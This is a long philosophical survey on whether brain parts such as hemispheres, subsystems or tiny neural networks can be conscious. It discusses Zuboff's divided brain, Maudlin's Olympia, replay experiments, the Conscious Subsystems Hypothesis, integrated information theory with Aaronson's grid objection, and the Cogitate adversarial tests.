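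Block's counterexample in *Troubles with Functionalism* is a body with conscious parts. Very small intelligent creatures in a distant region of space build ships the size of our elementary particles and fly them so that the ships behave just like those particles. Together, fleets of these ships act exactly like oxygen and carbon. Human colonists arrive and, unaware of the ships, breathe the air and grow food there. After some years, most of the matter in their bodies consists of inhabited ships.

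Block thinks the colonists would still feel pain. Putnam's clause implies that they cannot, because their bodies now contain vast numbers of creatures that can feel pain. It seems arbitrary for a person's pain to end because of a change inside her electrons when nothing has changed in her nerves or behaviour. A functionalist would find it hard to disagree, since the colonist's functional organisation is the same as before. Someone who identifies pain with a particular biological state could disagree more easily, though the ships imitate biology down to the chemistry.

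If Block is right, a conscious whole can have conscious parts. This removes one general objection to the idea that hemispheres are conscious, but it doesn't show that they are. The crew of each ship in his example have senses, preferences and memories, and we would think them conscious wherever they lived, but a patch of cortex doesn't have these things merely because it is part of someone who does.

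### The Conscious Subsystems Hypothesis

Some people who want to do as much good as possible have wondered whether hidden experiences should affect how they spend money. If larger brains contain more subjects, helping a human might matter more than helping a chicken in similar pain. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examine this idea. Their Conscious Subsystems Hypothesis is that brains have subsystems with conscious states that are inaccessible to the subject who reports experiences to us. They give this argument for it:

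1. Some neural subsystems would be conscious if they were operating in isolation.
2. A subsystem that would be conscious in isolation is also conscious as part of a larger conscious system.
3. So some neural subsystems are conscious.

To support the claim that isolation makes no difference, Fischer and colleagues cite another of Block's cases, in which the people of China communicate by radio and together carry out the functions of a single brain. If the whole system were conscious, it would have conscious parts, because the people would not lose consciousness by taking part. But this supports only the possibility of conscious parts, and the argument makes the much stronger claim that every part that would be conscious alone is also conscious inside the whole. A person with a radio keeps her own working brain, whereas a piece of cortex may do something quite different when connected than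 it would in isolation.

Even a small chance that the hypothesis is true could matter if the number of subsystems were large enough. A chicken has about 220 million neurons. If there were one subject for every group of neurons that size, a human brain would contain roughly 400. Fischer and colleagues suppose that we give each premise a probability of 0.2, and that there is one subject if either premise is false. The expected number of subjects in a human brain is then

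0.2 × 0.2 × 400 + 0.96 × 1 ≈ 17.

If subsystems could be as small as the smallest insect brains, which have about 10,000 neurons, a human brain could hold 8.6 million of them. If we give each premise a probability of only 0.05, and the same probability to the idea that the brain divides into conscious units of this size, we would still expect a human brain to contain about 1,076 subjects.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the number of subjects grows with the number of neurons. Fischer and colleagues think functionalism gives us no reason to believe this. They doubt that many groups of neurons have states with the right relations to sensory inputs, other mental states and behaviour, however complex their processing. A fruit fly's brain has about 200,000 neurons and evolved to keep the fly alive. It would be surprising if a group of 200,000 neurons in human cortex, which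 evolved to make a small contribution to a much larger system, also did everything a fly's brain does.

This is a good objection to counting neurons and dividing. It is less effective against someone who thinks a particular kind of local activity is enough for experience, however that activity relates to behaviour. It also doesn't apply well to hemispheres, because someone with a single hemisphere and the brainstem can evidently live a human life.

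Fischer and colleagues recommend against acting on the hypothesis. Chickens would have conscious subsystems too, which limits the advantage to humans to a factor of about 400. One of the more conservative estimates they cite makes campaigns for farmed chickens about 5,000 times as cost-effective as the best global health charities, if chicken and human welfare count equally. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the chicken campaigns would still be more cost-effective. The theories most favourable to consciousness in small subsystems also make it more likely that mites and ants, which are enormously numerous, are conscious. Finally, the probabilities are low and unstable, because a clever new argument could change them and no available experiment could check them.

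### Counting subjects that overlap

The calculations assume for simplicity that subsystems do not overlap, but this is hard to justify. If a conscious whole can have conscious parts, then some subjects already overlap, since the whole overlaps with each part. Nothing then obviously prevents two conscious parts from sharing some of their neurons. If they can, there may be no definite number of subjects.

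Hemispheres are the best candidates for conscious subsystems, since we know without relying on a theory that someone with one hemisphere is conscious. Strictly, though, the system that reports experience after surgery is a hemisphere with the midbrain and other deep structures. There is only one midbrain, so if each hemisphere already belongs to a conscious system before surgery, the two systems overlap there, and both overlap with the whole brain. Even if we count all three as subjects, that is far fewer than 400 or 8.6 million.

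Counting every overlapping subject gives absurd results. Suppose a brain could lose any million of its neurons and stay conscious, and each possible remainder counts as a subject. A brain with one per cent more neurons would have about 1.01 to the power of a million times as many subjects, a number over four thousand digits long. A headache in the larger brain would apparently be worse overall, by that same factor, than the same headache in the smaller one.

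We could count only subjects that don't overlap, but there would be many ways to choose them, such as the whole brain alone or several smaller parts. It seems better to ask how much distinct neural activity constitutes experience. All of your brain except one neuron has almost exactly the same activity as your whole brain, so its headache is your headache. Two small circuits that shared none of the activity that constitutes experience would have two separate pains, if they felt pain at all.

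The hemispheres fall between these cases. If the brainstem only keeps the cortex excitable, two conscious hemispheres could have separate pains, as two lamps can share a power supply. If brainstem activity is part of the pain itself, their pains would be partly the same event, so it would not be quite right to count them as either one pain or two.

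## Thought experiments that take a working brain apart

When surgeons disconnect a hemisphere, it stops receiving its usual signals and its activity soon changes. If it then felt nothing, we could not tell whether it had needed the other hemisphere or only the signals. In a thought experiment, we can supply the signals artificially, keep the activity the same, and remove the other conditions one at a time.

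### Zuboff's divided brain

In *The Story of a Brain* (1981), Zuboff describes a rich young man whose body is rotting except for his nervous system. His scientist friends put his brain in a nutrient bath and connect it to a machine that can produce any pattern of neural firing. They find out which patterns occur in people in very pleasant situations and produce those patterns in his brain. They disagree about whether neural activity causes experience or is identical to it, but they all think the right activity is enough for experience to occur.

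One night a drunken watchman stumbles, puts his arm into the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. The friends don't want to wait two months for it to heal. They first plan to connect each pair of separated neurons with a fine wire, but signals would take slightly longer to cross than in an intact brain, which would spoil the pattern. Radio would cause the same delay. Then one of them points out that they already know which signals each half would have received from the other. They can fit a cartridge to each cut surface and program it to deliver those signals at the right moments. The halves then no longer need to exchange signals, so they can be kept in different laboratories.

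Since the halves no longer affect each other, the friends see no reason to run them on the same day. They also see no reason to stop at two pieces. Ten centuries later, billions of people look after one neuron each, and a cartridge makes each neuron fire on schedule.

| Stage | What stays the same | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain in a bath | Firing pattern, timing, causal links, closeness | Body and surroundings |
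| Halves joined by wire or radio | Causal links, and nearly the same pattern | Closeness, exact timing |
| Halves with programmed cartridges | Firing pattern, exact timing, causal links within each half | Causal links between the halves |
| Halves run on different days | Pattern and causal links within each half | Timing between the halves |
| Each neuron in its own bath | Firing pattern and timing, which the keepers have gone back to respecting | All causal links between neurons |

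The character Cassander objects throughout that working around a condition doesn't prove it was unnecessary. The others ask how the neurons could detect the difference. Nothing in a hemisphere registers whether a signal came from the other hemisphere or from a cartridge. If they attached a mouth, it would say how much fun the man was having.

What the mouth says is poor evidence, because it would produce the same words whether or not anyone was having fun. The other reply shows only that each part is in the same state as before. If you separated the stones of an arch and used jacks to press on each one exactly as its neighbours had, each stone would be in the same state as before, but there would be no arch. An experience might similarly depend on how the parts act on one another, and not only on the state of each part.

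Zuboff ends the story by showing what happens if we never side with Cassander. A keeper called Spoilar notices that neurons of the same type are interchangeable, so one could fire repeatedly in place of all the others. If order doesn't matter either, a single firing of one neuron of each type would be enough for every possible experience. Insisting on the right timing doesn't help much, because so many neurons fire in any ordinary head that at each moment some would match whatever pattern the project requires. The young man's pleasures would then occur without the project. Spoilar's own experiences might also be scattered firings of this kind, in which case he has no good reason to believe the neuroscience that led him to this conclusion.

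We therefore have to reject one of the steps. The more natural one to reject is the programmed cartridge, because it removes the causal links between the halves. Requiring neurons to be close together is less natural, since neurons in a normal brain already have small gaps between them, and it is hard to see why a larger gap should matter if the same signals cross it on time.

Even then, each half could have its own experience, because the neurons inside it still act on one another. The cartridge also fixes a weakness in the argument that a hemisphere conscious after surgery was already conscious before it. That argument required the hemisphere's activity to stay the same, which a cartridge would ensure. If experience depends only on a thing's intrinsic properties, the half in the bath feels whatever it felt in the head, which might be nothing. Even if both halves had experiences, these would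 not add up to the single whole-brain experience that the friends wanted to produce.

### Recording a brain and playing it back

*Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) reworks Zuboff's story using techniques extrapolated from real laboratory methods. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while equipment records every action potential (the electrical spike a neuron uses to signal) in her brain. The experimenters hypothesize that these spikes cause her experience, and they test this in three steps.

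1. They play the recording back into the same neurons. Each neuron has a voltage clamp, a device that holds its voltage at whatever value the experimenter sets. The clamp overrides all other influences, so the neurons no longer make one another fire.
2. They use light to block every synapse in the brain, and play the recording again.
3. They cut out the visual cortex, move it away from the rest of the brain and play the recording into both pieces. They could go on cutting until every neuron was separate.

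She presses the button during the replay because the recording drives her motor neurons too. Does she see green?

If the experience does not occur in the first step, the same spikes in the same neurons can occur with or without it, so something besides the spikes must matter. If it does occur, it is hard to argue that it disappears in a later step. The synapses had no influence on the firing in the first step, so blocking or cutting them does not change the firing. The result is a conscious brain whose neurons lie in different places.

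Recording more of the biology doesn't remove the problem. Gidon and colleagues point out that we could imagine recording and replaying calcium levels, transmitter release or glial activity as well, and ask the same questions. A theory that identifies consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field is an exception, since the field might survive the first two steps but not the scattering.

They also ask why a brain should differ from a heart. If we recorded the activity of every heart muscle cell and played it back, the heart would still pump blood, even though its cells no longer triggered one another. But pumping is just moving blood, and we don't know that experience is just neurons firing. Experience could also require neurons to trigger one another, much as a conversation requires speakers to answer each other, which two recordings don't do even if they sound exactly like a conversation.

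Gidon and colleagues call replay a "plausible and decisive strategy" for finding out whether activity or cause and effect matters. It's difficult to see how it could be decisive, since the participant presses the button whatever she feels. Gidon and colleagues suggest that visual implants might give a clue, because if causal links matter, driving too many neurons at once could reduce what a blind patient sees. But if the implant made the visual cortex send exactly its normal signals to the rest of the brain, the rest of the brain would respond normally, and the patient would say that she saw normally even if the theory implied that she did not.

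The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *How much can we change the causality of the brain* (2022) replies that the experience is probably lost once the synapses stop working. On this view, being conscious of something includes connecting it with memories and being able to remember it afterwards, and a brain with blocked synapses would keep no trace of the replay. This is a stronger reason to doubt that the episode could belong to the participant's continuing mental life than to think that she felt nothing, since people also forget most of their dreams.

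The post also reports a Twitter poll by Anna Schapiro on a similar case, in which you wave to yourself in a mirror. Of the respondents, 70% thought you would still see yourself waving during the replay, 28% thought so after the transmitters were blocked, 24% after the neurons were moved to laboratories around the world, and 11% when the neurons fired in the wrong order. The large drop at the second stage is odd if the replay already does everything the synapses did. Perhaps many respondents imagined the replay as an addition to normal brain activity, as SelfAwarePatterns did.

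### Maudlin's idle machinery

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, thinks that Zuboff's story poses no problem for someone who identifies experience with computation. A system runs a program only if it passes through the right states and would have passed through others if its data had been different. When neuron A makes neuron B fire in the normal way, B would have stayed silent if A had not fired. Once a cartridge drives B, B fires regardless of what A does, so the neurons are no longer running the program.

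But Maudlin argues that this defence has an unacceptable consequence, because it makes experience depend on machinery that does nothing. He asks us to consider three claims:

1. Anything that runs the right program on the right data has a particular experience, such as a toothache, while it does so.
2. Nothing has that experience unless it is performing a non-trivial computation.
3. Whether a system has an experience at a given time depends only on its physical activity at that time.

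Suppose a clockwork machine called Klara runs the toothache program. It stores its data in water troughs, each either full or empty. If we know which troughs Klara visits in one run, we can lay them out in that order and build a simpler machine, Olympia. Its arm moves along the row and fills, empties or leaves alone each trough just as Klara would in that run, but regardless of what is in it, so Olympia would make mistakes with different data. Olympia is only replaying one run, so by the second claim it has no toothache.

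Maudlin then adds a stopped copy of Klara at each trough, set to the state that Klara would have reached there. If a trough held the wrong amount of water, a float would move and pull a chain, which would start the copy and stop the arm. Olympia would now respond correctly to any data, so it is running the program, and by the first claim it has a toothache. Yet when it runs on the original data, no float moves and no copy starts. The arm does what it did before, so by the third claim the copies can't make a difference.

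Maudlin uses a pinball table to argue that activity doesn't differ just because different things could have happened. Removing pins that the ball never goes near changes where it would have gone after a different launch, but not its actual path. He also supposes that Olympia's chains slowly rust. If the toothache depended on what could have happened, it would have to stop once the chains were too weak to start the copies, even though nobody pulls a chain and nothing else changes.

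The same problem could arise in a brain. Suppose two recordings of someone's brain activity match exactly, but between them she lost a synapse that played no part in either. If experience depends on the program, she might have been conscious during the first recording and not during the second. A defender of this view could say that such a small change to the program would change the experience only slightly. But it would still be strange for the loss of an unused synapse to make a toothache even slightly milder.

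In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle replies that Maudlin confuses performing a particular calculation with running a program. A water machine might be able to multiply any two numbers but only ever receive problems in which one is zero. Most of its parts would never move, yet we would need to know about them to say that it multiplies rather than always answering zero. Nobody concludes from this that multiplication isn't a computation. In the same way, Hardcastle thinks, a particular experience depends only on current activity, while being a conscious system depends on what else could happen.

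This makes the three claims consistent only by giving up the second. Hardcastle accepts that the simple arm has the experience, and that wind-blown leaves in a garden would have one too if they briefly imitated the state of her brain. Anyone who agrees has little reason to think the experience is lost at any stage of Zuboff's thought experiment.

The other option is to give up the third claim and accept that unused connections matter. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) require a computation to hold across a range of inputs and disturbances, "not merely along a single realized run", and its states to be real causal distinctions within the system, so that an observer can't create a computation by relabelling things. These conditions exclude a replay and explain why it isn't the same computation. It is still just as odd, though, that a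 toothache could end because a slack chain had rusted.

Maudlin concludes that running a program is not sufficient for experience. He thinks that what a system would have done in other circumstances may still matter, but only if the processes actually going on in it determine what it would have done.

### Three neurons

Someone could deny that the participant sees green during the replay because her neurons are not making one another fire, or because they could not have responded differently to a different light. Maudlin's argument counts against the second reason but not the first, and a small example shows how one can apply without the other.

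Suppose neurons A, B and C fire at 0, 10 and 20 milliseconds. In the connected version, a signal from the eye makes A fire, A makes B fire and B makes C fire. If the signal had not arrived, none of them would have fired. In the second version, we cut the connections and attach an electrode to each neuron, with a timer that makes the neuron fire at the same moment as before. If A's electrode failed, B and C would fire anyway.

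Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) provide a third version in *Does neural computation feel like something?*. They simulated a network of five neurons with two inputs. A green light switched on both inputs and made all five neurons fire, whereas a red or blue light switched on at most one input and made only one neuron fire. They recorded the response to green and replayed it with a simulated voltage clamp, which injects current only when a neuron departs from the recording. When the light was red, the clamp supplied the missing current and all five neurons fired. When the light was green again, the clamp injected nothing because the neurons already matched the recording.

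In that last case the neurons affect one another normally, but a different light could not have changed their response. Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser". They argue that if experience depends on computation, switching on a device that then does nothing could change or end an experience. The simulation shows that a clamp can be on without intervening. What this implies about experience has to be argued, since nobody supposes that the five neurons could report anything.

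We can clamp our three neurons in the same way. Three neurons are very unlikely to feel anything, so we let them stand for a whole system that has an experience in the connected version.

| | Connected | Driven separately | Connected, with idle clamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes B fire | A | B's own electrode | A |
| If A had stayed silent | B stays silent | B fires | The clamp makes B fire |
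| Experience depends on activity | Present | Present | Present |
| Experience depends on causal links at work | Present | Absent | Present |
| Experience depends on functional role, including possible responses | Present | Absent | Changed or absent |

Causal structure can also mean all the effects that parts could have on one another, whether or not they are having them now. Integrated information theory uses the term in this sense, and Gidon and colleagues think the theory implies that an idle clamp greatly reduces consciousness. In *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails*, Brette makes an objection like Maudlin's. If neurons in a colour area are silent, the theory treats the case differently depending on whether they could have fired, though the reason for their silence has no effect on the subject.

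A functionalist need not accept the last entry in the table. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if you dropped it. The idle clamps might similarly prevent the neurons from making responses they are still capable of. Gidon and colleagues would reply that the clamps have become part of the system, because the neurons can't enter the other states while the clamps are in place. Which description is right depends on where we draw the system's boundary, and knowing that the clamps restrict the neurons doesn't tell us where to draw it. But the functionalist can't make this argument about Olympia's rusted chains, which have lost the ability to start the copies.

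The view that only active causal links matter has the least strange implications here. On this view, scattered neurons don't produce an experience, and an idle clamp or a rusty chain can't end one. That is a reason to prefer the view, but it isn't proof. The view also leaves open how many neurons have to act on one another, and whether a chip could do the work of some of them.

If we supply an isolated part's missing signals by stimulating only the neurons at its edge, the rest can still respond to one another as they did in the whole brain, but they cannot if we clamp every neuron. If activity alone were enough for pleasure, we could record a pleasant experience once and produce the same pleasure by playing it into millions of separate neurons. In that case, as Spoilar realised, the neurons already firing in ordinary heads would provide that pleasure without any recording or playback.

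## How small a system scientific theories allow

Even if experience requires neurons to act on one another, we can't tell from philosophical argument alone how many neurons it takes or what they have to do. But each scientific theory of consciousness describes a process that is supposed to produce experience, so we can look for the smallest system in which that process could occur. Depending on the theory and how literally we read it, that system might be most of a brain or only two neurons.

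### Broadcasting, feedback and self-monitoring

At any moment, many specialised systems in your brain are working without your noticing. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, these systems compete to put information into a shared workspace. The workspace broadcasts the winning information to many other systems, such as those for memory, planning and speech, and this broadcast makes the information conscious. In the version that neuroscientists usually test, the broadcast begins with an "ignition", in which activity suddenly strengthens and spreads across distant parts of the cortex.

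The theory seems to require a fairly large part of the brain. You could remove the eyes and limbs, since a dreamer can do without them, and perhaps the speech areas too. But without any consumers, there would be nothing to broadcast to. A face area on its own therefore couldn't have an experience, however active it was. An isolated hemisphere might, because it has its own frontal and parietal areas. Bayne and colleagues take the theory to imply that an island of awareness needs ignition in both frontal and parietal areas, or in substitutes that do the same job.

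The theory doesn't specify how many consumers are enough. It also matters whether they must use the information or only need to be able to use it. If the ability is enough, an experience could depend on a memory system that is inactive at the time, like the idle machinery in Maudlin's argument.

Recurrent processing theory, which Victor Lamme developed, requires much less of the brain. When you look at an apple, signals pass forward from early visual areas to later ones, which then send signals back. Lamme thinks the forward sweep is unconscious and seeing begins with the feedback. If so, sensory cortex can produce an experience without any broadcast to the frontal lobes. G.K., the patient who denied seeing a face on his left, may have experienced the face if there was enough feedback in his visual cortex.

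Some of the evidence for this theory comes from experiments in which people fail to see a picture when something interrupts the feedback. This suggests that feedback is necessary for seeing in a person whose brain otherwise works normally. It doesn't show that feedback would be sufficient in an isolated piece of visual cortex.

According to higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if the subject also represents itself as being in it. Your brain may register the pressure of your shoes all morning, but you feel it only when you also represent yourself as sensing it. A pleasure circuit would produce no felt pleasure unless something also represented the pleasure. How much tissue this adds depends on what counts as representing. If representing a state takes a thought such as "I am in pain", the system needs concepts, including some idea of itself, and many animals may not qualify. If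 it only takes a signal that reliably tracks the state of another part, a few neurons could be enough.

David Rosenthal, who developed one of these theories, accepts that someone could have the higher-order state without the state it represents, and that it would seem to her just as if she had both. In that case, a device could omit the pleasure circuit and keep only the part that represents pleasure.

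### A handful of neurons

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, take such theories literally. They argue that for each model of consciousness, we can describe a tiny network that has every feature the model mentions but that hardly anyone would call conscious. These are their examples:

| Proposed mark of consciousness | Smallest network that has it |
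|---|---|
| Feedback | 2 neurons, each connected to the other |
| A loop of perception and action | 2 neurons, one that senses temperature and one that switches a heater |
| Synchronised firing | 3 interconnected neurons |
| Competition that settles into a stable resonance | 7 neurons: 3 competitors, 3 inputs and 1 controller |
| High complexity, on a measure from 1998 | 9 neurons in 3 clusters |

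The argument also extends to global workspace theory. Suppose three small groups of neurons compete to excite a fourth group, which sends the winner's signal back to all of them. The fourth group broadcasts to several consumers, though the whole network might have only a dozen neurons. Herzog and colleagues think higher-order theories have the same problem.

Adding requirements to a theory doesn't exclude small systems if a small system can meet each one. A theory might require attention, for example, but input from a few more cells can make a network favour one signal over another. Requiring cognition doesn't exclude them either, since a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people do, presumably without feeling anything.

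The network of nine neurons is the most elaborate example and the least realistic. The 1998 measure, an ancestor of integrated information theory, is higher for groups of neurons that interact strongly with each other, have many possible states and are only loosely connected to everything else. Herzog and colleagues therefore give each neuron a state made up of many binary digits. The three neurons in a cluster settle the first digit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, the second in 50, the third in 25, and so on. All the votes finish within 200 milliseconds however many digits there are, so the complexity can be as high as we like. But the eighth vote would have to take less than a millisecond, and a single spike lasts about that long. Real neurons couldn't do this, although faster artificial elements might.

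One possible reply is that these networks are too small to be conscious. Herzog and colleagues ask us to imagine ten billion neurons in a row, each connected only to its two neighbours. It is hard to see why this row would be conscious if a row of three is not. A minimum amount of complexity is more plausible than a minimum number of neurons, but a theorist who proposes one has to say how to measure complexity, how much is enough and why.

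Another reply is that feedback or broadcasting produces experience only under certain background conditions, such as the activity in the upper brainstem that Block includes in the total basis. The people in the experiments met these conditions, but two neurons in a dish don't. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it means the theories would explain less. They would explain why an awake person sees one thing and not another, but not why she has any experience at all. Herzog and colleagues accept that feedback and the other proposed mechanisms may be necessary parts of a sufficient condition. If the missing part is a function, such as keeping other neurons excitable, a few extra neurons could probably perform it. If it is a particular kind of synapse or living tissue, the theorist has to explain why two neurons made of the right material are not enough.

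According to Herzog and colleagues, Lamme responds by accepting that even a very small network has an almost vanishing amount of consciousness. This avoids an arbitrary threshold but leaves it unclear what happens when conscious networks join. Connecting two conscious networks of three neurons might produce one experience, leave two, or create several new ones in different combinations of neurons. A brain contains an enormous number of feedback loops, and the theory has to explain why we don't have a separate experience for each.

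*Single-Neuron Theory of Consciousness* proposes that a "chorus of minds", each belonging to a different neuron, produces behaviour that looks like the work of one mind. In *Hierarchical consciousness*, Riddle and Schooler (2024) instead arrange the brain's integrated systems in a hierarchy, from single neurons up to large regions, with the unified consciousness we know at the top. They leave open whether the lower systems have experiences or only process information.

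### Integrated information

Integrated information theory also allows very small systems to be conscious, but it has a rule for deciding which ones are. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist, introduced the theory in 2004. He starts from features that he thinks every experience has. For example, an experience is unified, so you see a room as a whole rather than its left and right halves separately. He infers that the physical basis of an experience must be a system whose parts affect one another in a way that would be lost if we divided it. Tononi calls the size of this loss Φ (phi) and identifies it with the amount of consciousness.

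A simplified example illustrates the idea, but the theory's current formula is much more complicated and may give different numbers.

Suppose a system has two elements, A and B, each of which is either 0 or 1. At every tick of a clock, A takes B's previous value, and B takes A's. If the system is now in the state 10 (A is 1 and B is 0), it must have been in the state 01 one tick ago. The present state rules out all but one of the four possible earlier states, which gives 2 bits of information about the past, since each bit halves the number of possibilities.

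Now we cut the connections and feed each element random values in place of the other's signals. A's present value is the last random value it received, so it carries no information about A's past, and the same is true of B. Together, the separate parts carry 0 bits about their pasts, so the cut has destroyed 2 bits.

In a second system, each element copies itself. The present state of the pair again gives 2 bits of information about its past. But A's present value alone gives 1 bit about A's past, and B's alone gives 1 bit about B's, so separating the two loses no information.

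| | Each copies the other | Each copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Information the pair has about its past | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Information A has about its own past | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Information B has about its own past | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Loss when we cut them apart | 2 bits | 0 bits |

In this simplified form, the first pair is one integrated system, and the second is just two things side by side.

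A larger system can be cut in many places, and its Φ depends on the cut that makes the least difference. If two of the integrated pairs sit next to each other unconnected, a cut between them loses nothing, so the four elements together have a Φ of 0, although each pair still has 2 bits. There are more than 500 million ways to divide 30 elements into two groups, so finding the least damaging cut soon becomes impractical, and nobody can calculate Φ for a brain or for the girl's isolated hemisphere.

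If the theory is right, a tiny system is enough for experience. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, say that some very simple systems may have a little consciousness, but that a heap of sand, a group of people or a network in which signals only travel forward has none. They also think that a digital computer would experience next to nothing even if it faithfully simulated a human brain, because experience depends on how the computer's physical parts affect one another.

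### Only the highest value counts

The theory also has to explain why you don't have billions of minds, since most large parts of your brain are integrated to some degree. Under its exclusion rule, only the system with the highest Φ among those that overlap is conscious.

Suppose we link the two integrated pairs with a weak connection, so that the four elements together have a value of, say, 0.1 bits. The rule allows only the pairs to be conscious, whereas without it there would also be a faint third experience. If we strengthen the connection until the four elements together have a higher value than either pair, the larger system becomes conscious and the pairs no longer are. The same could happen to people. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* describes a workshop whose members communicate so intensely that the group's Φ exceeds their own. The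 group would then become conscious and its members unconscious.

Under exclusion, as under Sider's maximality rule, a hemisphere could be conscious alone but not while connected. Sider's rule is about which things we call conscious, whereas exclusion is meant to be a fact about nature.

Tononi gives two reasons for thinking that only one of several overlapping systems is conscious. The first is that an experience has definite contents. When he looks at his hands on a piano, he sees them in colour, and he is not also having a poorer experience of the same scene in black and white. The second is parsimony, since we shouldn't suppose many overlapping conscious systems if one is enough.

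In *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, Blackmon (2021) replies that the first reason shows only that the person looking at the piano doesn't have the poorer experience, which leaves open whether part of his brain does. If it did, he wouldn't notice, just as he doesn't notice the experiences of the person next to him.

Blackmon's main objection is that exclusion makes consciousness extrinsic. Suppose a system S is part of a larger system T, and T has the highest Φ, so S is not conscious. We then make an exact physical duplicate of S. It isn't part of anything like T, but it receives the same signals at the same times from simple devices that follow a fixed schedule, like the cartridges in Zuboff's story. Nothing that overlaps the duplicate has a higher Φ, so the duplicate is conscious even though S, which is in the same physical state and receives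 the same inputs, is not.

This has some strange consequences. Someone could in principle make you unconscious without changing anything in the conscious part of your brain, by building that part into a larger system with a higher Φ while keeping its usual incoming signals. If you knew that the theory was true and that you were conscious, you could deduce, without looking, that you were not part of any such system.

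A defender could reply that, in the theory, "intrinsic" means that consciousness consists in a system's causal power over itself, not that its surroundings make no difference to whether it is conscious. This removes the contradiction but makes the exclusion rule harder to justify. S has the same causal power over itself as its duplicate, so if consciousness consists in that power, we would expect both to be conscious. Blackmon also doubts that exclusion is parsimonious, because it reduces the number of conscious things but requires two kinds of thing, one conscious and one not, for the same physical description.

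He recommends dropping the exclusion rule and letting conscious systems overlap. Other physical properties work this way. For example, a room has a temperature, and so does each half of it. But dropping the rule would bring back the many overlapping subjects and the problem of counting them. Blackmon mentions that Hedda Hassel Mørch prefers to keep both the rule and the intrinsic nature of consciousness, and to deny that more fundamental properties constitute consciousness. However, that doesn't explain why S and its duplicate differ.

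Even without exclusion, Φ would not be fully intrinsic to a system, because its value also depends on background conditions outside the system. Blackmon compares Φ to weight, which depends on local gravity. He suggests that researchers look for a counterpart to mass, a property of the system itself that determines what its Φ would be in any surroundings.

### A conscious grid

In the post *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that it might be harmless to attribute a tiny amount of consciousness to a thermostat. He objects to integrated information theory because it implies that simple devices could have far more consciousness than we do.

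He considers a system that multiplies a long list of numbers by a matrix. This is equivalent to evaluating a polynomial at many points, which is useful for correcting errors on scratched discs. He chooses the matrix so that, wherever we divide the system, each side's output depends heavily on the other side's input. On his simplified definition of Φ, about half of the information in the system is integrated. With around a hundred trillion numbers, this system, which only does arithmetic, would have a higher Φ than any plausible estimate for a human brain.

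In a long reply, which Aaronson discusses in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi accepted the conclusion and offered an even simpler example, a flat square grid of XOR gates. A two-input XOR gate is an electronic switch that gives 1 if its inputs differ and 0 if they match. Under his theory, a large enough grid would be conscious. Aaronson estimates that the grid's Φ grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates, so a grid with a hundred times as many gates would have about ten times the Φ. If the gates were in a single line, Φ would stay very small however long the line was. This is consistent with the view of Herzog and colleagues that adding neurons to a row isn't enough.

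Tononi argued that we shouldn't reject this result just because it seems absurd, since people once thought it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. He also tried to make it seem less absurd with the example of looking at a blank wall, when you are aware of many locations, some to the left of others and some further apart than others. He thinks a physical system must have a corresponding structure to produce this experience, and that a grid has one.

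Aaronson answers that a rope also looks structured, with some points to the left of others, yet according to the theory a line of gates is not conscious. As for common sense, he compares the theory to a thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice. We would throw away the thermometer, because boiling water is one of the examples that taught us what "hot" means. Similarly, he thinks we understand "conscious" partly through clear examples of things that are not conscious, such as walls and error-correcting codes.

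The comparison is not quite fair to Tononi. We can feel the difference between boiling water and ice and check it in many other ways, such as putting the ice in the water, but we can't check whether a grid feels anything. We may be sure that it feels nothing mainly because it does nothing that reminds us of a person or an animal, and neither does an isolated hemisphere.

But Tononi needs positive evidence, which he takes from human brains. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, yet removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. The theory can explain this, because the cerebellum's modules have few connections between them and so integrate little information. Aaronson objects that the cerebellum might have its own consciousness. Patients without a cerebellum can tell us only that they themselves are still conscious.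 If we dismiss a conscious cerebellum as implausible, we can dismiss a conscious grid for the same reason.

Findings about the cerebellum bear on which parts of the brain contribute to the experiences people report, but not on whether a system that reports nothing has experiences.

### Testing two of the theories

The Cogitate Consortium ran the largest experiment on these theories so far. Its members included supporters of global workspace theory, supporters of integrated information theory, and neutral researchers. They agreed in advance what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

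The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, which stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Researchers recorded their brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, with magnetic sensors outside the head or, in 34 patients with epilepsy, with electrodes inside the skull. They tested three main predictions:

- **Where the brain holds the content of an experience.** Workspace theory predicts that the prefrontal cortex carries this information. Integrated information theory expects to find it mainly at the back of the cortex. In the electrode recordings, a computer program could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy from activity at the back and about 70% from prefrontal activity. The direction a face was turned was clear at the back but mostly undetectable in the prefrontal cortex, though participants could see it plainly.
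- **How the experience lasts.** Integrated information theory predicts activity at the back of the cortex for as long as the picture is visible. Of 657 electrodes there, 25 showed this. Workspace theory predicts a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appears and another when it disappears. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts in the main analysis.
- **Which areas work together.** Integrated information theory predicts lasting synchrony between early and later visual areas, but the researchers found only brief synchrony. The planned analysis also failed to find the prefrontal connections that workspace theory predicts, although a further, exploratory analysis did find some.

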